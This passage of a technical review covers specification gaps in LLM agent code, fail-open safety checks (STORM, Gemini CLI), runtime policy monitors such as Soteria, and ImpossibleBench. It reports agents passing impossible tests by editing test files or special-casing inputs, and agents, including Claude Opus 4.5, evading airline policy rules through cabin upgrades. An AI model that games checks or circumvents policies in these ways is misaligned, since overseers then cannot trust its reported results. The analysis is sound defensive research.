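Overall, programs enforce 78 per cent of the constraints they impose, but in the prompt phase 67 per cent are only requests to the model. Some of these can hardly be more than requests, since no program can verify that a model has reasoned carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints, in 27 agents, concern form, which code can always check. For example, the market analyst in TradingAgents, a financial trading system, is told to choose at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains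 a tool call.

Weng and colleagues found that code checks 97 per cent of the implemented postconditions, which apply after the model replies. But 72 per cent of the expected postconditions have a gap, the highest rate of any phase. The rate is 62 per cent for preconditions and 47 per cent for prompt constraints.

The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different lists. The 97 per cent describes the checks that exist, and it is high almost by definition, because a rule that a program merely asks the model to follow belongs to the prompt phase. The 72 per cent describes the checks that the job needs. Suppose the program that reads invoices does the following with each reply:

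```
implemented    remove any text around the record
               parse the record
               try again if parsing fails

expected       the record parses
               the amount is the total on this invoice
               the currency is the one on this invoice
               a due date the invoice doesn't print is null
```

All three implemented postconditions are in code (100 per cent). Only one of the four expected postconditions holds, so the gap rate is 75 per cent.

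In the 40 open-source agents, the most common mechanisms after a model call extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) and handle errors or retry (479). Checks that a value is on a list or within a range appear only 114 times. Overall, these mechanisms do more to keep the agents running than to check whether a reply is acceptable. The agents also seldom request structured output (59 constraints in 19 agents), although it would make replies easier to check.

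Code checks something both before and after the model call at 82 per cent of call sites, but only 26 of 492 call sites, or 5.3 per cent, satisfy every constraint in their expected contract. Weng and colleagues consider this gap their central result. A call site counts towards the 82 per cent if it has one check on each side, however trivial. The invoice program above would count if it also made sure that the scan was not an empty file.

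That is a demanding standard. Across all phases, 37 per cent of the expected constraints are satisfied. If a call had four of them and satisfied each independently with that probability, it would satisfy all four with probability

0.37⁴ ≈ 0.02.

Even if developers satisfied 80 per cent of the constraints, only about 41 per cent of such calls would satisfy all four. The 5.3 per cent therefore results mostly from the 63 per cent gap rate and is not further evidence of neglect. Partial gaps make up 39 of the 63 percentage points, so in most gaps the program checks the property, but only for some values or in some circumstances. The median call site satisfies a third of its contract, which is probably the fairer summary.

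Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found a similar pattern of common but uneven checks in 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, the agent had several routes to similar actions, such as a shell, a browser and plugins. Of those, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but the controls did not always cover equivalent routes. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control was present, so their results cannot show how many controls are inadequate.

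### A gate that looks for "No"

Before STORM writes about a topic, it asks a model whether the topic is appropriate. The model must answer exactly "Yes.", or "No." with one of four numbered reasons. STORM rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it after any other reply, even if it isn't "Yes.", so it can misread the model's answer.

| Reply | What the program does |
|---|---|
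| "Yes." | Approves the topic |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects it |
| "no" | Approves it |
| "I can't discuss this subject." | Approves it |
| "Nothing here breaks the rules." | Rejects it, because "Nothing" begins with "No" |

Weng and colleagues point out the lower-case "no" and the refusal. The last row follows from the same test and shows that the test can also reject a suitable topic. The function fails closed when its code raises an exception, so its author had thought about failure, and it fails open only on a reply the author did not foresee.

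Reversing the test would fix this. The program would approve a topic only when the reply was exactly "Yes.", and a refusal, an empty reply or a misspelling would lead to a rejection or another attempt. Constrained decoding could also restrict the model to the five permitted answers. Neither change would catch an incorrect "Yes."

### A policy check that allows what it cannot judge

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional check on tool calls. A model receives a proposed call and a security policy, and must choose whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The function that calls the model has six return paths, and five of them allow the tool call, including when the model's reply is empty or does not parse and when the request to the model fails. The function can deny a call only if the reply parses. If a tool has no policy, the model judges the call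 against an empty one.

As a backup, two later guards block the call if a checker raises an exception. They never act on a failure of this checker, because it has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. A model that is working normally will usually send a reply that parses, so five paths out of six does not mean five calls out of six. But the checker approves any call it has failed to judge, so an attacker who could make the model's reply unreadable would get an approval.

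If the function had passed the exception on, the guards would have blocked the call, but the agent would then have been unable to use any tools while the checking model was unavailable. Asking the user is a reasonable compromise when a check can't be completed, and the function already has a return value for that.

The check appears to be the setting that Gemini CLI's documentation lists as "Enable Context-Aware Security". It is off by default and uses an LLM both to generate security policies and to enforce them. The setting's name, `enableConseca`, matches Conseca, a design by two Google researchers, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025). Their design also generates a policy for each task, but enforces it deterministically. This avoids the risk of misreading a model's reply during enforcement, although the model may still write a bad policy.

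### A tool that was not among the candidates

JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, uses a language model to plan a task and choose the tools or other models to carry it out. In one test, which involved no attacker, the list of candidate tools for a subtask was empty. The model should have chosen nothing, but in all five runs it named a tool that was not on the list. The model made up these names, but they matched entries in JARVIS's full catalogue, so the program could act on them.

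A contract for the choice takes two lines:

```
choose a tool for a subtask
    require   candidates ≠ ∅
    ensure    choice ∈ candidates
```

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". The precondition would have stopped the program from sending the model a question that had no right answer, as with the reactions to a post without replies. The postcondition covers the case in which there are candidates but the model's answer is not one of them. Checking that the tool exists would not be enough, because these tools existed.

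Both conditions are easy to check because the program made the list itself. Meeting them doesn't guarantee that the chosen tool suits the subtask. Judging that would require some understanding of the tool and the subtask.

### Which gaps did harm

Weng and colleagues then looked for gaps with consequences for security. They counted a gap if a bad value, from an attacker's text or the model's own error, could reach the program and something then acted on it without a further check. This excluded 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps. The largest excluded group was 716 gaps that arose before the model replied. In another 303, a validator or an independent check stopped the bad value.

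The excluded gaps may still be harmful. The rules left out 132 gaps whose only effect would be a failed run or a worse result, so a gap that let a research agent put a wrong figure in a report would not count. They also left out gaps that need a non-default setting, which presumably covers Gemini CLI's policy check. The screening is therefore of little use to anyone more concerned with wrong results than with attacks.

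In 176 of the remaining 290 gaps, the missing constraint had nothing to do with the danger. For example, a program might fail to reject empty replies, when the harmful reply is not empty. That leaves 114 gaps in which enforcing the constraint would have blocked or narrowed the route to harm. Ten recurring patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps and for all but one of these 114:

| Pattern | What the program does | Gaps | Gaps on a route to harm |
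|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | Calls the model without checking the input | 330 | 3 |
| Unchecked content | Accepts a reply without checking its content | 253 | 20 |
| Partial format check | Checks only part of the required format | 249 | 11 |
| Underspecified prompt | Leaves part of the task out of the prompt | 242 | 8 |
| Fail-open handling | Replaces an invalid reply with a default | 146 | 1 |
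| Unvalidated action | Runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 23 |
| Path-dependent check | Checks on the main path but not on another | 101 | 23 |
| Faulty request assembly | Alters the input or fails to set off untrusted text | 93 | 12 |
| Over-broad authority | Gives the model more tools than it needs | 90 | 10 |
| Prompt-only check | States a rule in the prompt that needs code | 43 | 2 |

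The most frequent gap almost never occurs where it could lead to harm, but unvalidated actions and path-dependent checks often do. SWE-agent, a coding agent, has a path-dependent check because it enforces its rule of one action per reply with one parser but not with others. Fail-open handling looks less dangerous here than the examples suggest, although it accounts for 44 per cent of the cases where the code permits what the contract forbids.

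The 114 gaps come from 60 underlying faults, which Weng and colleagues call mechanisms. For each fault, they passed a bad value to the real code. They rated nine as critical. In all nine, the program used the model's output to choose its next operation, parsed it into data or ran it. The researchers suggest developers start with calls of this kind, which are easy to find.

The next test was whether a model would produce the bad value. Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 triggered, two of them without needing a model. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy engine correctly denied a click in every run, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain marker. In one run, the model refused a malicious request and mentioned the marker while explaining why, and Codewhale ran two fragments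 of the explanation.

These tests show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. They used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in place of each agent's usual model. The team tried up to ten wordings for each mechanism, stopped at the first that worked and repeated it five times, so a result of five out of five describes a wording selected because it had already worked. In 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model or a safety filter around it refused to produce the bad value, so a developer who switches to another model could lose that protection even if the agent's code stays the same.

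### What a fix in code could do

Weng and colleagues wrote a patch to enforce the missing constraint in each of the 38 mechanisms. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. The original attack or error failed against all 38 patches, and a variation of it failed against 35. They judged that 23 patches fixed the fault completely.

For some of the other 15, the constraint itself was hard to check in code. A program can check that a tool is on a list, but the goal-pursuing loop in DeerFlow, a research agent, needs a judgment about meaning that can't be made by pattern matching. Others, such as Voyager, lacked a hard boundary around the code they ran, or needed infrastructure that a patch could not add. In three cases, the remaining issue was outside the constraint or was a risk the project had deliberately accepted.

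The same team chose the attacks, wrote the patches and tested them, so an outside attacker might get past more than three of them. The result is still good evidence that the missing constraint mattered in these 38 cases, since adding it stopped the fault from working. Three fixes that only labelled untrusted text in the prompt did worse. One removed the effect, one changed nothing, and the third had no effect to remove. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are consistent with prompt-only constraints being weak.

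### Who decides what a call should guarantee?

The figures of 63 and 5.3 per cent depend on the expected contracts, which a model derived from another model's description of the job. Three researchers approved these contracts, but no developer of the 40 agents wrote them. Weng and colleagues call the result a "normative reconstruction" and acknowledge that other analysts might accept slightly different constraints.

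The paper first defends its standard against the suspicion that the code influenced it, since the specification agent had read the code. Reviewers who had not seen the code flagged 48 descriptions as containing implementation details, but excluding these changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Also, 15 per cent of the expected constraints correspond to nothing in the code, so the agent cannot have copied them from it. This evidence is convincing, but copying is a less serious concern than the possibility that the contracts demand too much, because copying would have hidden gaps and made the agents look better than they are.

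The reviewers' agreement bears on that only in part. Weng and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, with the better-known Cohen's kappa beside it. Both have the form

(pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₐ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two measures estimate chance differently, and this makes a large difference when nearly every item is acceptable.

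Suppose two reviewers judge 100 constraints. Both accept 92, both reject 2, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 94 per cent, and 95 per cent of their judgments are acceptances. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a score of 0.93. For kappa, it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives 0.37. Both scores are correct descriptions, because the reviewers agree about most constraints but about only two of the eight that at least one of them rejected.

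| What the reviewers judged | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the description is free of implementation details | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Whether the expected constraint is necessary, not too strict and correctly placed | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Whether the verdict on the constraint is right | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Two people given an expected constraint and the code nearly always agree on whether the code satisfies it, so the verdicts are reliable. They agree less on which constraints should not be expected. Even perfect agreement would show only that reviewers with the same guidelines accept the same constraint when a model proposes it, and the developers might know of a reason to leave it out.

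Similarly, the required description of a failure shows that something could go wrong without the constraint, but not that the failure is likely or serious enough to justify a check. A developer could reasonably decide that an occasional empty summary is acceptable. The tests with real code offer better evidence, but the 38 mechanisms that triggered involve only 68 of the 1,697 gaps, or 4 per cent. For most of the others, the claim that the program needs the constraint rests on the derivation agent's argument and the reviewers' approval.

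A fixed catalogue of faults avoids some of this dispute. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) collected nine poor coding practices from research papers, documentation and software projects, including calls that request no structured output and calls that don't fix the model's version. Their detector found at least one of the nine in 73.5 per cent of 692 open-source projects. Because the rules are fixed, they could compare the detector with a manual audit, which showed that 91.3 per cent of its reports were correct and that it caught 71.8 per cent of the cases. But none of the nine practices concerns what a program does with a reply it can't read, and to find a fault there, someone has to decide what the reply is for. A project could therefore pass all nine rules and still approve every unreadable verdict, as Gemini CLI does.

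The developers could write the contracts they expect for a sample of their own calls, without looking at the derived ones. Comparing the two sets would show how many of the 2,699 constraints the developers consider necessary. It would also show what the derivation agent missed, which agreement between reviewers cannot show.

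## Soteria, which checks tool contracts before and during a task

Companies often have written policies that specify some of what an agent's calls should guarantee. An airline's policy, for instance, lists the conditions under which an agent may cancel a reservation. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns such policies into rules that a program can check against the record of an agent's tool calls. In the paper's framework, Soteria, a model first writes a plan, and a verifier tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. A monitor then checks each call during the task, because the model that carries out the plan may depart from it.

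Tools often don't apply the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline tool that checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it. The tool will carry out a cancellation that the policy forbids, without an error. A retail tool that checks whether an order is still pending would reject the request if it isn't, so a separate check would only repeat the tool's own.

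### Contracts for one call and rules for the record

In Soteria, each tool has a contract (P, Q), where P is a precondition on the tool's arguments and Q is a postcondition on the arguments and the result. For a payment tool, P might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and Q might require a confirmation number. The contract covers a single call, regardless of what happened before it.

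Policy specifications cover the whole record, in which each entry contains a tool, its arguments and its result. He and colleagues write them as formulas in first-order logic. For example, the agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it:

```
∀c: Cancel-Resv.  ∃c′: No-Flown.
    c′ ≺ c   ∧   c′.rid = c.rid   ∧   c′.result = true
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ≺ means "comes before". So for every cancellation c, there must be an earlier call c′ to the tool No-Flown, with the same reservation ID (`rid`) and the result "true". An agent that runs the check, gets "false" and cancels anyway breaks the rule.

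### The refund rule, symbol by symbol

Another of their rules requires a refund's amount to come from the reservation:

```
∀c: Refund-Resv.  ∃c′: Get-Resv.
    c′.r ⇝ c.amount   ∧   c.rid = c′.rid
```

- `∀c: Refund-Resv` applies the rule to every refund call c.
- `∃c′: Get-Resv` requires a call c′ to the tool that looks up reservations.
- `c′.r ⇝ c.amount` requires the refund's amount to depend on r, the result of that lookup. This is the value-flow check.
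- `c.rid = c′.rid` requires the refund and the lookup to concern the same reservation.

To check the arrow in a plan, the verifier gives each variable a list of the tools whose results went into its value. A constant has an empty list, and a variable that receives a lookup's result has the lookup tool on its list. When the plan calculates a new value, its list combines the lists of all the variables in the calculation.

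Suppose reservation RES123 cost 400 dollars for two passengers, and the policy allows a full refund. The agent has also looked up RES456, which cost 650 dollars. The verdicts below follow from the verifier's rules:

| How the plan sets the refund for RES123 | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A number the model made up | 900 | Rejected |
| A made-up number that happens to be right | 400 | Rejected |
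| The price the customer claims to have paid | 900 | Rejected |
| `resv.total` | 400 | Accepted |
| `resv.total * 2`, because there are two passengers | 800 | Accepted |
| `resv.total * 0 + 900` | 900 | Accepted |
| The total of RES456 | 650 | Accepted |

The check rejects made-up amounts, even if they happen to be correct, but it accepts any calculation that uses the record, so doubling the total passes. Multiplying the total by zero also gets around the check, because the record then appears in the calculation without affecting the amount.

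The last row passes because the lists name the tool, not the individual call. The verifier finds a lookup of RES123 and an amount that came from some lookup, but doesn't establish that the amount came from the RES123 lookup. If the agent had looked up only RES456, the comparison of reservation IDs would have failed.

The check can also reject a correct amount. If the policy sets a flat refund of 50 dollars for economy tickets, a plan might read the cabin class from the record and then set the amount to 50. The amount depends on the record, but because it is written as a constant, its list is empty and the check rejects it.

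During the task, a model writes the arguments of each call as text, so there may be no calculation to analyse. The monitor is meant to use metadata about where each value came from, but He and colleagues don't explain how it gets this metadata for a number the model wrote. Their evaluation doesn't show how either, because the refund rule is only an illustration and none of the 98 formulas they list for the evaluation contains the arrow. Those formulas compare values instead, for example by requiring the reservation ID in a cancellation to equal the ID in an earlier lookup.

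### A cancellation plan that fails its proof

A customer asks the agent to cancel RES123. In a simplified version of the policy, the agent may do so within 24 hours of booking if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The planning model writes a plan in a small typed language, shown here in shortened form:

```
cancel (rid: text, reason: text, time: text)

LOOKUP        resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)
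              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)
              go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24   go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise      go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     res = call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)
              go to DONE
```

The names in capitals are the plan's states, and a condition such as `hrs <= 24` is called a guard. The plan ends at DONE or NOT_PERMITTED.

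The verifier examines the plan without calling any tools. For each state, it builds a formula Σ, the symbolic state, which describes every combination of values the variables could have there. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to Σ, and a branch adds its guard. At DO_CANCEL, for example,

Σ = Q(Get-Resv) ∧ Q(Hours-Diff) ∧ hrs ≤ 24.

Soteria then produces proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the plan is sound, and sends them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Some obligations cover the tool contracts and require that whenever the plan calls a tool, Σ and the guard imply the tool's precondition P. Others cover progress and require that the plan can reach every state and that at least one guard is true at each branch. The guards above cover every number of hours, but if the planner had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the plan would get stuck on a reservation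 made exactly 24 hours earlier.

The remaining obligations concern the policy's rules, each of which must hold at the end of every path through the plan. To express the rules, the verifier adds a step counter and a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions. The counter and logs exist only in the proof. "For every cancellation" becomes "for every entry in the cancellation log", and "comes before" becomes a comparison of step numbers.

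On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the No-Flown log has none, so no earlier check can satisfy the rule. Dafny reports that the proof failed, and Soteria sends the planner a message that identifies the rule. The planner then has to add a call to No-Flown and branch on the result. If it added only the call, the proof would fail again, because No-Flown can return "false" and the rule requires "true".

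In the main experiments, the planner could retry up to eight times. It could also use a library of verified sub-plans for procedures such as cancelling. When it did, the verifier relied on each sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the one with the most complete proof and warns the model that carries it out about the unproven rules.

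### Blocking and recovery during the task

The model that carries out the task receives the plan as a flowchart, which gets shorter as results arrive. The model may still call any tool. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record and checks the tool's precondition and the policy rules.

Suppose the model looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor finds no successful No-Flown check, blocks the call and reports the missing check to the model. The model calls No-Flown, gets "true" and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. If the answer were "false", the monitor would keep blocking the cancellation, and the flowchart would show the model the branch for declining the request.

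After a call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition Q and aborts the task if they don't match, since the proof relied on Q. This catches a cancellation tool that returns an uncancelled reservation, but not a false answer in the right form. For example, if No-Flown returns "true" for a flight that left this morning, the monitor accepts the answer and the agent cancels a reservation it shouldn't have.

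Blocking also can't enforce a rule about what must happen later. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the agent hasn't broken that rule when it writes the file. The verifier can use the plan to prove that the reading step follows the write on every path. The monitor looks for unmet obligations at the end of the task, when it is too late to block anything.

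### How other monitors compare

Soteria's monitor is one of several programs that check an agent's actions as it works. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules that each have a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. In simulated household tasks, the rules cut the agent's completion of hazardous instructions to zero in all ten categories, while its completion of safe ones fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

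*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which can also query a tool's current state. One of its rules allows a refund only to a gift card or to the payment method on the order, and Agent-C looks up that payment method in the shop's data even if the agent never did. Soteria's monitor relies instead on what earlier calls returned. Most of Soteria's rules require only that a lookup happened earlier, so an old lookup satisfies them as well as a recent one.

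*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) replaces formulas with an LLM, which reads the conversation each time the customer writes and tells the agent which step of the procedure comes next. Agent Behavioral Contracts combine preconditions with invariants, governance policies and recovery mechanisms. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) develops them further.

| Monitor | What it can look at | What happens after a violation |
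|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The request, the steps so far and the proposed action | It stops the agent, asks the user, runs a set action or has the model reconsider |
| Agent-C | The record of calls and the tools' current state | The model generates another call |
| PolicyGuide | The conversation and the tool results | It blocks the call once and names the missing step; an immediate second attempt gets through |
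| Soteria | The record of calls | It blocks the call and refers the model to the plan |

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an LLM plays the customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line. They compared it with an agent with no guardrail, NeMo Guardrails (in which an LLM judges each call), AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Every agent had the policy in its prompt. A task counted as a success if the benchmark's own evaluator accepted the outcome and the agent broke no rule.

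Soteria's conformance was 100 per cent for all four models on all three benchmarks. The baselines ranged from 41.9 to 93.0 per cent. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best baseline for each model and benchmark in brackets:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
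| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

On Toolathlon, agents that broke no rule still failed more than four tasks in five. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria. Soteria still has the higher success rate because that rate counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, and the unguarded agent broke a rule in 8 of its 13. Many of the Toolathlon rules are good habits, such as listing a directory before writing a file, so a user who cared only about the finished file would have been better off without Soteria.

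Soteria raised Opus's completion rate on the customer service tasks even when rule violations are ignored, from 64.0 to 88.0 per cent for the airline and from 53.5 to 90.4 per cent for the shop. The cost of an airline task rose from about 32 to 80 cents, partly because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, Opus cost less than half as much with Soteria as without it.

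### Do the plans help, or only the monitor?

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, with the two models below:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan without verification | 74 | 44 | 54 | 32 |
| Verification added | 80 | 46 | 56 | 32 |
| Sub-plans added | 80 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
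| Monitor added | 100 | 60 | 100 | 62 |

Verifying the plan alone made little difference to conformance, probably because the model often departed from the plan. Most of the improvement came from the monitor. For Gemini, the monitor raised success from 38 to 62 per cent, while the share of tasks completed stayed at 62 per cent.

The table has no row for the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show whether verified plans are worth using. AgentSpec is the closest substitute. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec and Soteria each completed 60 per cent of the airline tasks, and AgentSpec completed 50 per cent without a violation. When He and colleagues repeated the test five times, allowing Soteria three retries instead of eight, Soteria's average success was 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage over an ordinary monitor is therefore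 uncertain for this model.

The evidence that plans help is stronger for Opus on the retail tasks. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a person instead. With Soteria, it made the change in every task that required one. Its conformance without a guardrail was already 87.7 per cent, so preventing violations can explain only a small part of the improvement. The plan probably helped by showing the model which change to make. But the part-by-part test covered neither Opus nor the retail tasks, so a plan without a proof might have worked just as well.

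Results from Kang and colleagues also suggest that an agent needs guidance when its calls are blocked. They tested GPT-5.4 on the same airline benchmark. With ToolGuard, which checks calls with fixed code, the model's success rate rose from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent on tasks where it should refuse a change, but fell from 43.3 to 21.2 per cent on tasks that required a permitted change. With PolicyGuide, which tells the agent what to do next, both rates rose, to 97.9 and 58.7 per cent.

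### Were the baselines too weak?

In the same study, GPT-5.4 completed 80.0 per cent of the retail tasks without a guardrail, and PolicyGuide raised this only to 80.9. In the study by He and colleagues, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 per cent without a guardrail. In the one by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, completed 71.8 per cent of tasks on the earlier τ-bench, also without a guardrail. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, simulated customers and versions of the benchmark, but 53.5 per cent still looks low for Opus.

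One reason may be that He and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to low wherever that setting was available. They also had each model play its own customer, while Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer throughout. Soteria ran at the same low reasoning effort, but its planning rounds gave the model more chances to work through the task. A fairer comparison would let the baseline use as much computation for reasoning as Soteria uses for planning, and this might reduce the gap considerably.

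### What 100 per cent conformance measures

He and colleagues define a conforming run as one that satisfies every tool precondition and every formula in a set Φ. Their monitor blocks any call that would violate a formula in Φ, so the conformance score must be 100 per cent unless the monitor has a bug or an agent leaves a later obligation unmet. The result shows that the enforcement works, but it doesn't test whether the formulas express the policy.

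Agent-C reached 100 per cent conformance in the same way, without a plan. Kamath and colleagues report this result for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with task completion a few points higher than without a guardrail. The comparison by He and colleagues does not include Agent-C, although they cite it.

The low scores of the other monitors are harder to interpret. He and colleagues translated their formulas into AgentSpec's format, so AgentSpec should have blocked the same calls. But with Haiku on the airline tasks, the agent still committed 21 violations, compared with 28 without a guardrail. Kamath and colleagues also found incomplete conformance with AgentSpec, averaging 82.27 per cent for open-weight models, and they point out that its rules can't refer to a tool's state. AgentSpec's conformance may therefore partly reflect which rules could be expressed in its format.

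Writing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark. An LLM drafted them from the policy and the tool descriptions, and He and colleagues checked the draft clause by clause. They also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. It would be sensible for a company to do the same, but here it means the evaluation tasks helped shape the rules used to score them, so new tasks might expose errors that these 207 did not.

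An experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a more independent score. It adds a program with policy rules to the τ²-bench airline tasks. A run counts as wrongful if the agent makes any change outside the benchmark's own list of expected changes, so an error in the program's rules can show up as a wrongful run. The program refused 33 calls. The share of wrongful runs fell by 19 percentage points, and the share of tasks passed rose by 15.

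### Violations that satisfy the formulas

Some of the 24 airline formulas are looser than the policy. The policy sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay three passengers 300 dollars in total for a delay, when the policy allows 150, and the run would still count as fully conforming. Another formula permits cancelling any insured reservation, although the longer cancellation plan in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or weather.

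The monitor cannot check some other rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Soteria can check for the lookups, but it cannot check what was said because its record contains no messages. For example, none of its 24 formulas requires the customer to have agreed to a booking, although that condition is on PolicyGuard's checklist.

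An agent can also satisfy every formula and still defeat a rule's purpose. In an unguarded run described by He and colleagues, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy allows business-class reservations to be cancelled. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had called No-Flown. But an agent could satisfy all 24 formulas by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and calling No-Flown before cancelling. The second lookup would show business class, and the formulas allow a change of cabin.

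The benchmark's designers may not object. The run got full credit because the final database matched the expected one, which would normally include the upgrade. But an expected answer can itself break the stated policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists several airline tasks in the original τ-bench where this happens, for instance because the expected answer cancels without a qualifying reason. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task.

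Claude Opus 4.5 found a similar loophole in the same benchmark. It got round a ban on changing basic-economy flights by upgrading the cabin first, according to Anthropic's account, which is quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The behaviour stopped when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. A model can follow such a statement, but a monitor needs a formula that links the upgrade to the later change or cancellation.

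He and colleagues checked their formulas by hand. Two other projects automate parts of that work. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold together, which exposes contradictory rules. In *Tether* (2026), a developer describes a bad state, and the system tries to prove that no sequence of calls allowed by the policy can reach it, or else looks for a sequence that does. A developer could ask, for example, whether the rules ever allow an agent to cancel a reservation that became eligible only through an upgrade. But someone would have to think of the upgrade first. He and colleagues found the workaround by reading the record of a run that the benchmark had passed.

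## Coding agents that pass tests and specifications without doing the task

Soteria's formulas restrict the calls an agent makes. When an agent writes software, the contract has to distinguish acceptable programs from unacceptable ones. Most projects do this with a test suite. A stricter option is a formal specification, a postcondition that a verifier such as Dafny tries to prove holds for every input.

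Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent asks a coding agent for a function, `lowest(q)`, that returns the lowest of several price quotes. There is always at least one quote, and each is a whole number of at least 1. The company could write either of these postconditions:

```
tests            lowest([5, 3, 8]) = 3
                 lowest([6, 4, 2]) = 2

specification    for every list of quotes q and every quote p in q:
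                 lowest(q) <= p
```

The tests check the answer for only two lists. A function that returns 3 for the first list and 2 for every other list passes both tests, a shortcut known as special-casing. The specification covers all lists but only requires an answer no higher than any quote. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and Dafny could prove this. If the agent can edit the file with the tests or specification, it can also change the contract to fit its code.

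### Tests that no correct program can pass

When a program passes the tests on an ordinary task, someone still has to read it to find out whether it does the job. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks where a pass is itself evidence of a shortcut, because the tests contradict the task description. A model created these contradictions by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects.

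In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong value, as if `lowest([5, 3, 8])` had to return 4. In the conflicting version, two tests expect different results for the same input. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that would pass with the original fix or with no fix.

No program could satisfy both the tests and the description. Agents had instructions to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. They could still read and edit the test files, and they received feedback after each failed submission.

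The ideal score on the one-off SWE-bench tasks is 0, but GPT-5 passed 76 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48 and o3 passed 39. The models took far fewer shortcuts on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks. On SWE-bench, the models took shortcuts more often on tasks whose original version was easy, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the shortcuts.

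Zhong and colleagues sorted the shortcuts into four categories. Some agents edited the tests, and some wrote special cases for the tested inputs. Others returned objects that count as equal to anything a test compares them with, or recorded earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their shortcuts.

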